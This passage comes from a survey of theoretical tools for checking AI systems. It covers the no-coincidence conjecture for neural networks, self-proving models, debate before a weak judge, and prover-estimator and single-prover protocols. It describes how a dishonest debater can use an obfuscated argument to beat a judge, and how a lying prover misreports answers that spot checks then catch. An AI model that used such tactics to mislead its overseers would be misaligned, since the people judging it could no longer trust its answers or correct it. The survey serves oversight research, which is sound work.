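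The conjecture remains unproven. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it probably cannot be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a checker that seems to work. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of this conjecture for neural networks. In their version, the surprising property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. This is a coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. In deep, wide random networks, they are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero on Gaussian inputs. ReLU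 doesn't qualify because its average is about 0.4. Two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation grows with depth. Subtracting the average from each ReLU's output fixes this.

Dunbar and Aaronson say that proving the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If the conjecture is false, AI models may contain circuits that nobody can explain.

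Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. Many cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and someone could scramble a network's weights in the same way. The Alignment Research Center therefore hopes to record structure as it forms during training and use that structure as the explanation. It has no non-trivial example of this that it fully understands.

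Research has made more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output on Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it. They track the means and covariances of the units' values from layer to layer, along with higher-order quantities that measure how far the values are from Gaussian. For networks with polynomial activation functions, n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, their theorem gives a method about n times faster than sampling for high-precision estimates.

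In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. This could help with claims about tiny failure rates, for which sampling is too slow. But the results cover random weights and Gaussian inputs, which trained language models do not have. The method also requires a formula for failure, so it does not solve the problem of defining harm.

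### Models that prove their answers

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct. Suppose a model outputs 7 as the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35, along with the equation 7 = 2 × 91 − 5 × 35. The verifier confirms that 7 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Every common divisor of 91 and 35 must divide the right-hand side, so none can be larger than 7. More complex problems may need several rounds in which the verifier sends random queries and the model responds.

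*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a guarantee in which the verifier is sound against every prover, while the model's ability to convince it is measured over a distribution of inputs. If a model fails to convince the verifier on 2% of inputs, users get no verified answer for those inputs, but a wrong answer still has only a small chance of passing.

A self-proving model's proof comes close to a TFNP witness, but it covers only one answer, not the model's behaviour on other inputs. The method also needs an explicit definition of a correct answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the work on self-proving models concerns computations that already have interactive proofs. The verifiers in that work are hand-crafted, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). A learned verifier could handle less formal questions, but it would reintroduce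 the errors of a learned judge.

### Debate before a weak judge

Debate is meant for questions that only human judgement can settle. In the protocol that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. Suppose one model claims that all 1,000 passages of a contract are correct. A judge working alone would have to read every passage. In a debate, the opponent has to find a faulty passage and present it as a counterexample, and the judge reads only that one.

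Longer debates can handle claims that alternate between "for all" and "there is", because one debater makes the "for all" choices and the other makes the "there is" choices. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. This theorem still holds for computations that consult a black box, which matters because human judgement is a black box. A single prover can also convince a verifier of any PSPACE statement, but that theorem does not carry over to such computations.

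Chen and colleagues list the practical assumptions behind debate. The two models must have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them must be truthful. The last assumption depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute.

A dishonest debater can violate that condition with an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime and divides the claim into a million subclaims, each stating that the number has no factor in a particular range. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is composite, so some subclaim must be false. Finding a false subclaim is therefore a total search problem, but it may be intractable, because repeating the search within the false range would factor the number. If the judge accepts only a specific false subclaim as a refutation, an opponent who can't find one loses even though the number is composite.

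*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) instead has one model, the prover, divide the question into subclaims and its opponent, the estimator, assign each a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and claims that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, the estimator can give every subclaim a probability slightly below 1. These small doubts add up to a large doubt about the main claim, without the estimator having to locate the factor.

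The guarantee for honest provers holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. According to AISI's agenda, the estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary and asks researchers to prove this or find natural assumptions under which it can be avoided.

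Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough when the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction ε of the human answers change. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 answers favour a design, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A dishonest prover would have to misreport at least 1,000 answers to reverse this, and checking 30 random answers would catch at least one false report about 96% of the time. The number of human answers to check grows roughly as 1/ε. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover first commits to its answers by sending checksums, so it cannot change them during the checks.

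A few changed answers can overturn a claim that something never happens, since one bad passage makes the whole contract faulty. Asking five people about each of the 1,000 passages and taking the majority view guards against individual mistakes, but changing three of the 5,000 answers can still reverse the conclusion. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with a black box, because some computations reach conclusions that depend on every answer.

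Both approaches establish at most what the human judges would say, so errors that many judges share remain. Debate can also cause harm without any false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that honest debaters who follow the rules may still reveal undesirable information in the transcript. It is also difficult to hide evidence from the judge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies debates in which only the prover receives the witness. If the honest opponent is efficient, a single-prover protocol can give the same guarantees, so the paper's limits on hiding a witness from a single verifier also apply to debate.

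The table compares these substitutes with a TFNP witness.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Cost of checking | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFNP witness | Any solver | One polynomial-time check | None for the stated relation |
| Explanation of a surprising circuit | Anyone who finds it, perhaps by monitoring training | Polynomial time, if the conjecture is true | The circuit may lack the property |
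| Proof of a model's own answer | The model | An exchange with a fixed verifier | A small chance of accepting a wrong answer, and no proof for some inputs |
| Debate | Two competing models | A few human judgements | Judges' errors, unequal debaters and flaws that nobody can find |
| Single prover with spot checks | One untrusted model | About 1/ε human judgements | Judges' errors and a small chance of missing a lie, for robust conclusions only |

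AISI considers every current debate protocol insufficient in some way. It also wants a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness, because the existing theorems guarantee nothing when debate cannot find the right answer. As a first attempt, AISI suggests calling a model honest if no small circuit can distinguish the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. A circuit that could do so would be a short witness of a violation, but checking that witness would require knowing which runs were correct.
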